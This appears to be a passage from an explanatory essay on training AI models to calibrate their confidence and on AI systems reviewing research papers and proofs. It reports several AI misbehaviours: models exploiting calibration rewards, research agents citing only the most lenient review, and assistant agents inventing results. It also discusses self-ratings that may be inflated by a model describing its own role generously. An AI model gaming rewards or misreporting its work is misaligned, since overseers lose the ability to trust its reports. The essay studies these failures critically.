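where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. A confident wrong answer now earns −1, while a wrong answer given with 5% confidence costs almost nothing.

The two parts of the reward need the right balance. If the scoring penalty counted double, a model that gave an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and honestly reported that chance, would earn 0.30 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12 on average. It could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models do exploit some reward designs on practical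 datasets.

An agent's reward is harder to design, because no single step is simply right or wrong. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) scored the confidence the agent stated at every step against the final result of the attempt. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It made six attempts at each task and earned rewards for both success and accurate confidence estimates.

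Training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. But the agent could have achieved most of this improvement simply by lowering its estimates overall. Before training, its average estimate was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. After training, the average was between 8% and 16%. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that estimated 5.7% at every step would have scored 0.054.

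The 5.7% is misleading, because the agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts. Failed attempts presumably run longer and so contribute more steps. The length of an attempt is therefore a strong clue to its result, and a rule that only counted steps had a better AUROC across all steps than the trained agent. To remove this clue, Hathidara looked separately at the first three steps, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A comparison version, rewarded for success and for stating its confidence in the right format but not for accuracy, reached only 0.71.

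Training made the agent better at recognising difficult tasks. In one test before training, its first estimate was a 50% chance of success on all 64 tasks. After training, its first estimates had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But it did not become detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although few tasks had both kinds of attempt to compare. A user could rely on such an agent to pass a hard task to a person, but not to notice that an attempt has gone wrong and start again. In TextWorld, another text game, training did make the agent better at comparing attempts, but only in the first few steps.

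### Keeping the ability that the model is assessing

Training a model to predict its success can change how often it succeeds. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families to decide whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system. They first had each model attempt every question five times to see which it could solve. They then trained it to choose correctly, either by giving it the right decisions to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or by letting it try decisions and rewarding the correct ones (reinforcement learning).

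The simplest form of imitation, training models to output only the decision, badly damaged their ability to solve problems. On average, models kept 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. In one case, a model's decisions moved closer to what it could solve before training, while its ability declined. Reinforcement learning preserved almost all of the models' performance and usually produced better decisions.

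Some imitation methods taught the model its overall success rate but not which questions it could solve. In mathematics, one version of Qwen3-4B trained this way chose to solve 82.4% of the questions itself and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting every question. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

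Yang and colleagues report that the trained models also made better decisions on datasets and subjects outside their training. Users need this because an agent will often face tasks that its developers did not include in training.

### From one field to another

The same training can teach models to forecast results other than their own success. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 forecasting questions from published biological data. A typical question is whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the drug has this effect. The researchers already know the answer from an experiment they withhold, so the model can learn from thousands of resolved forecasts without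 waiting for new experiments.

The researchers tested two models from 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without special training. Both were fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Unlike the software agents, these models gave probabilities that were too low. The researchers had balanced the questions so that half of the hypotheses were true, unlike in the original data, so the low estimates may have been more sensible for biological hypotheses in general. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

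A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, overtook both after training with proper scoring rules. Its best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. The AUROC also rose, so the model must have learned more than the right average. It was trained on 32,000 questions in each of three areas of biology, and could learn from them which kinds of related experiment were informative.

To test transfer, Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two of the areas and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over, but its discrimination did not. It kept 26% to 70% of the Brier score improvement from full training, depending on the area. This makes sense if the model had learned facts about particular kinds of experiment, which are little help in a new area.

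Calibration may have transferred to the third area because half of the hypotheses in each area were true, as the researchers acknowledge. A model that had merely learned to give estimates averaging 50% would still be calibrated on average there. In a field where only 10% of hypotheses were true, its estimates would average 40 percentage points too high.

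## AI systems reviewing their own research

Tests can check an AI agent's estimate of its own success on a programming task within minutes. Research papers have no such tests, and their authors learn what a few other researchers think within months but may wait years to find out whether the findings hold up or matter to anyone. AI agents now write research papers too, and the agents' developers often ask another AI system to review the papers.

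### Six days on two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined both AI agents' research and the reviews of it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and internet access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

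The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, by altering its weights. The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions less accurate, but not for harmless differences.

The agents did all the programming themselves, and the authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on the alarm had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "proof by example". He added that the signals it tried don't work in his own experience either, so the agent was probably right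 about those and wrong only to generalise. A later check of only whether those signals worked would have missed the fault in the reasoning.

The two graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate rapidly without human help. Blind reviewers might have graded the papers more generously, but NeurIPS would have rejected both without review because they exceeded its nine-page limit.

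### What the agents did with criticism

Each agent could request a review from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents also sent drafts to outside AI reviewing services, but only the Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave a verdict.

| Reviewer | Paper on personas | Paper on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reviewer | 3/10, then 4/10 three times | 4/10 ten times |
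| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Accept, twice | Accept, twice |
| Author of the original paper | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

On the self-reviewer's scale, 4 out of 10 was a "weak reject". In their self-reviews, the agents identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked personality traits and sweeping conclusions from a handful of tests. But they gave serious and trivial faults about the same weight.

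The one score of 3 was useful because it led the agent to run the stronger experiments that the review called for, and one of them overturned its paper's main claim. After that, both agents mostly responded to criticism by claiming less and adding caveats. This made their papers more honest, and Nguyen praised his paper for documenting its limitations, but neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The task required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing worth publishing could not say so and stop.

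The Stanford reviewer was the only one to recommend acceptance. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. This kind of selection becomes more misleading as an author consults more reviewers. Suppose each of four independent reviewers has a 20% chance of accepting a bad paper. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so an author who reports only the most favourable verdict could report an acceptance for more than half of bad papers.

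### A reviewer that always says no

The self-reviewer rejected two papers 14 times, and the experts agreed that both were bad. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot establish how accurate the self-reviewer is, because it may reject every paper. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would agree with the conference about 75% of the time.

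The two rejections are slightly better evidence of a useless reviewer that rejects everything than of a good one. The useless reviewer would certainly have rejected both papers, whereas one that recognises 90% of bad papers would have rejected both 81% of the time, assuming independent verdicts. The other 12 rejections add little evidence, because they concern revised drafts of the same two papers.

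The scores are no more informative. The alarm paper got 4 out of 10 in all ten rounds, perhaps because the revisions never improved it or because the reviewer gives most papers a 4. The personas paper's score rose by a point over four rounds even though the number of weaknesses the reviewer listed rose from 10 to 20, so the length of the list didn't determine the score.

Kirgis and colleagues think the self-reviews were too generous, since most gave a "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance. They suggest that harsher scores might have persuaded the agents to change course. That is possible, given the effect of the score of 3, but the agents had already ignored more than a dozen rejections.

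An easy next step would be to show the same reviewer the human-written papers on the same two questions. If those also got 4 out of 10, the self-reviews' overall verdicts would be worthless, even if their individual criticisms were sensible. Two more papers would be too few to give a reliable error rate, but they could reveal a reviewer that rejects everything.

### Rating the criticisms one by one

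An author may care more about whether the criticisms are right than about the verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

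GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as those reviewers. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but the models' correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the models' criticisms did not appear in any human review.

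The comparison probably favours the models. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine, including small requests they never meant to be important. The human reviewers might have scored higher if they had been limited to their five best points. The models also often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over several files, and exaggerated minor problems.

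These papers had all been published, and both of the agents' papers were bad, so neither study can show whether an AI reviewer gives good papers better verdicts than bad ones. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used a wider range of papers. They condensed 120 published management papers into short pitches containing the research question and theory but no methods or results. The papers came in equal numbers from four journal tiers, and the task was to identify each paper's tier.

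| Who judged the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading AI models, on average | 31.1% |
| Journal editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on other papers' tiers | 59.2% |

The leading models did little better than chance. They placed too many pitches in the favourable tiers and bunched their answers towards the middle, which made them poor at telling pitches apart. Kim and colleagues' models erred in the other direction by exaggerating minor problems, so an AI reviewer can evidently be too harsh about details while being too generous about the work as a whole.

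Training helped a great deal. A small model trained on 4,479 other pitches and their tiers beat the 48 editors and board members. But the right answer in this test depends on where the paper was published, which editors and reviewers decided. A model trained on such decisions will learn what a field rewards, including its fashions and prejudices. It might accurately predict where a paper will appear but not whether the paper's claims are true.

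### Tests with known answers

Laboratories check an instrument by measuring samples whose properties they already know. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) applies this idea to AI reviewers. The reviewer gets a case that an expert has verified, to test whether it invents problems. In separate conversations, it gets copies of the case with one fact changed, to test whether it finds real ones.

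The reason for using both kinds of case is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 75% of the papers that reviewers see are bad.

| Reviewer | Bad papers rejected | Good papers rejected | Chance that a rejected paper is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Harsh | 90% | 80% | 77% |
| Discriminating | 90% | 20% | 93% |

A test with only bad papers can't distinguish a harsh reviewer, who rejects almost everything, from a discriminating one, who rejects only bad papers. This difference matters to an author because a rejection from the discriminating reviewer should worry her, even though one from the harsh reviewer tells her almost nothing.

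Lavinda tried the method on the free version of ChatGPT, using one organic chemistry experiment and five altered versions of it. The model noticed three of the five changes. When she then told it that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what, it found the other two. In one of these, it recognised that the scale of the experiment was wrong but did not correct the resulting calculation, so finding an error and repairing it should be scored separately.

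For the correct version, the model gave the right answer but also raised some speculative doubts. One correct case is too few to estimate how often the model raises false alarms. The teaching assistant's hint makes that rate more important, because a reviewer who is told that something is wrong may find more faults in sound work as well as in faulty work. Lavinda also scored the answers herself, knowing which version was which, and presents the trial as a demonstration.

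*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a project that tested AI models on papers that their authors had withdrawn, which gave the researchers known samples without having to construct them. The top reasoning models did best, but the researchers still recommended human oversight. Another project gave models the same economics papers under different authors' names and institutions. A paper's rating should stay the same whatever names are on it, so the test works without knowing how good the paper is. According to a summary that Reinstein and colleagues mark as provisional, the models favoured elite institutions.

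Known samples work best for errors that an expert can define. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) consider ten things that reviewers judge and find only one fairly easy to verify at the time, which is whether the paper reports everything it should. Reviewers can partly check correctness, but nobody can verify novelty or importance when the decision is made. An experimenter can plant a wrong unit in a paper but not a known amount of importance, and a lack of importance was one of the main complaints about the agents' papers.

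### When author and reviewer share a model

The agents' own reviewer had not seen the notes, failed attempts or plans behind the paper, so it could notice when a paragraph made no sense to a newcomer, which the author might overlook. But it had the same training as the author. If Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly treats a statistical method as valid, a fresh copy will probably make the same mistake.

A second reviewer adds more protection when its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If each reviewer misses 30% of serious errors, two reviewers whose mistakes are independent will both miss 9%. Two copies of the same model that always miss the same errors will both miss 30%, so the second review uses more compute without catching any more serious errors.

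Using a reviewer model from another company may not solve the problem. The three AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study came from three different developers. By the study's measure, the criticisms raised by pairs of these models overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. The models had the same instructions and the same limit of five criticisms, which may account for some of the overlap. Still, three models are likely to bring fewer separate points of view than three people.

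Agreement alone is not a fault, because accurate reviewers agree by being right. The models that Gong and colleagues trained make it possible to estimate how much agreement accuracy explains. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Two judges who each choose the right tier 57% of the time, and whose errors are independent and spread evenly over the other tiers, will agree on

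0.57² + 0.43²/3 = 39%

of the pitches. Chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.2. The trained models' actual kappa was between 0.50 and 0.60. Some pitches may simply be easier than others, which also raises agreement, but the models probably share many of their errors. That would not be surprising, since Gong and colleagues trained them on the same pitches. Among the human judges kappa was at most 0.05, so they had few errors in common but not much accuracy either.

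Using the same model as author and reviewer does less harm when the reviewer can check more than the author's text. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the main agent delegated some of the work to assistants and instructed itself to double-check their results. The researchers found five cases in which an assistant had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent had caught all five. It could compare the assistants' reports with the files and data, whereas the reviewer of the finished paper saw only the paper. The researchers may have overlooked cases that the agent also missed, so five out of five may overstate its success rate.

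Radar gave physicists outside evidence about the speed of light. An AI reviewer could get similar evidence by rerunning the experiments on new data or checking a disputed claim against the original source.

Independence also depends on who decides what to do with a review. Wang and colleagues propose that before a criticism becomes a recommendation, someone other than the person or system that wrote it should check whether the evidence supports it. The agents decided for themselves which reviewers to believe. If an organiser had fixed the reviewers in advance and set a rule for combining their verdicts, the agents would have had no reason to quote the lenient one.

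### Measures that developers' models produce

Developers also use their models to measure how much the models contribute to research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

A constant bias in Claude's favour cannot explain the increase. If the rating model wrongly counted a tenth of all work as led by Claude, the February figure would have been about 10%, not under 1%. But a bias that grew between February and August could explain part of it. This might have happened if Anthropic changed the rating model or its instructions, or if Claude wrote more of the records that the rating model read and described its own role generously.

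The rating also measures who led the work rather than how good it was. Claude Opus 4.8 led nearly everything in the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues set up, from the choice of hypotheses to the final draft, and both papers failed. An index that counts leadership would have given both projects the top score.

To check the ratings, Anthropic could have researchers outside the project rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's answers. It could also include some projects in which everyone agrees who was in charge. But human ratings need checking too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's earlier research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

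Anthropic had used similar ratings before, in its Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), for which it asked Claude questions about anonymised records of conversations, including how successful Claude had been. The success rate fell as tasks became longer, and Anthropic points out that outside tests have found the same pattern. This suggests that the ratings can distinguish harder work from easier work, but the rates themselves could still be wrong, because ratings that were 20 points too high on every task would produce the same pattern.

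Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* relied on internal evidence because public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. That reason is fair, but as Kirgis and colleagues note, the evidence included a rising success rate on open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. Open-ended work has no answer key, so it is difficult for the model to judge, as it was for the agents' reviewer.

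### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can determine whether some research is correct. A mathematician or a model rewrites a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so the same model can safely find the argument and formalise it. One model did both for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results published in August 2026.

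On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. The others depend on readers to check them. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

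The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. The collection now has 719 manuscripts, and independent reviewers have not yet checked most of its claims.

Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts mean an error rate of at least 0.4%. The true rate could be higher, because this counts only what one company found in a day. Manuscripts that build on one another can also fail together, as these three did, so a single undiscovered mistake might invalidate several more.

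A formal proof leaves three other questions open. One is whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In 2022 a reader noticed a typing error in a problem that OpenAI had published with a formal proof. The error applied a condition to the function *f* instead of *g*. Polu (2022), who worked on the project, replied that this made the problem much easier and that the proof was still valid for the statement as written. The checking program had worked correctly, and only a person who compared the formal statement with the intended one could find the error.

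The second question is whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had instead found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about, so the announcement was wrong even if every proof was correct. The ten August results had formal proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

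The third question is whether anyone can learn from the proof. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the October manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, which it called "a serious hallucination". Two models from one developer can therefore disagree, but this doesn't show which of them is wrong. The dispute over that proof's correctness is easy to settle if the proof has a formal version, and otherwise needs an expert.

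When OpenAI released the ten results in August, Willison (2026) remarked that it had not said how many problems its model had failed to solve. In October, OpenAI said that it had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 families answered one problem, that would be about 9% of the problems. The model may also have solved problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, so this is not quite a success rate.

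The formal proofs could also supply the known samples needed to test AI reviewers. A researcher could give a reviewer the ordinary written versions of proofs that a computer has confirmed, mixed with the withdrawn manuscripts and proofs with planted errors, and count how many of each it accepts. But proofs that a model can formalise may be more straightforward than the rest, so a reviewer could do well on them and badly on the proofs where people most need its help.

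### Whose track record is it?

A formal check can finish while the model that wrote the proof is still in use. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Expert review of a major result that lacks a formal proof usually takes months or years.

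AI models don't stay at the front of the field for long. Kim and colleagues compared humans with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but their paper already includes benchmark results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR's review of Anthropic's assessment applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to repeat their study with newer models when they published it. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years for citations to NeurIPS papers to accumulate. A similar study of papers that agents write in 2026 would produce results in 2033, when few people would still be using those systems.

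Old papers have known outcomes, so new models can be tested on them without waiting, but the models may already have been exposed to those outcomes. A model exposed to reports of a failed replication can reject the original paper without evaluating it. Gong and colleagues therefore used only articles published after June 2025, but still could not rule out that some commercial models had been exposed to them. Using recent papers reduces this problem, but the only outcome available for them is usually another early judgement, such as which journal accepted them.

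If a developer keeps an old version of a model, researchers can run it again years later exactly as it was, which they can't do with a human expert. They could then ask it for new judgements, which would be free of hindsight bias and faded memory as long as the model had no access to later information. This would show how good the old version was, but it would help people decide whether to trust its successor only if the two versions are alike.

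When a new version of an AI system replaces an old one, how much the old version's record should count is a matter of judgement. Suppose the old version's favourable reviews proved right in 60 of 100 cases, and the new version's have proved right in 18 of its first 20. If all the old cases count, the estimate for the new version is 78 out of 120, or 65%. If the old record counts only as much as ten cases, the estimate is (6 + 18)/(10 + 20), or 80%. These two records aren't enough to determine the right weight. That would require looking at earlier replacements to see how closely each new version's results followed those of the version before.

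An AI system's performance depends on more than its model. In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the same questions to Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning switched off. The resulting papers were so poor that the researchers did not send them to the human authors. A record of "Claude Opus 4.8" that combined these runs with the later ones would not accurately describe either set. When the researchers tried GPT-5.6 Sol with different software on one of the questions, most of the same failures appeared, including weak experiments and no original contribution. Some weaknesses may therefore persist across models and developers, although one additional run is weak evidence.

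An organisation that keeps papers, expert reviews and later outcomes can reuse them to test each new AI reviewer on the day of its release. It needs to add cases regularly, because published ones end up in training data and models improve quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months. Keeping some cases private slows their spread into training data but makes it harder for outsiders to check that the cases are fair.

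Users can apply these records only if they know which system they are using. Lavinda could not identify the model behind the free version of ChatGPT that she tested, so her results cannot be added to any model's record. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI has not named the model that wrote the October manuscripts either. Unless OpenAI names it, mathematicians could spend years checking the proofs without learning which later system their verdict applies to.
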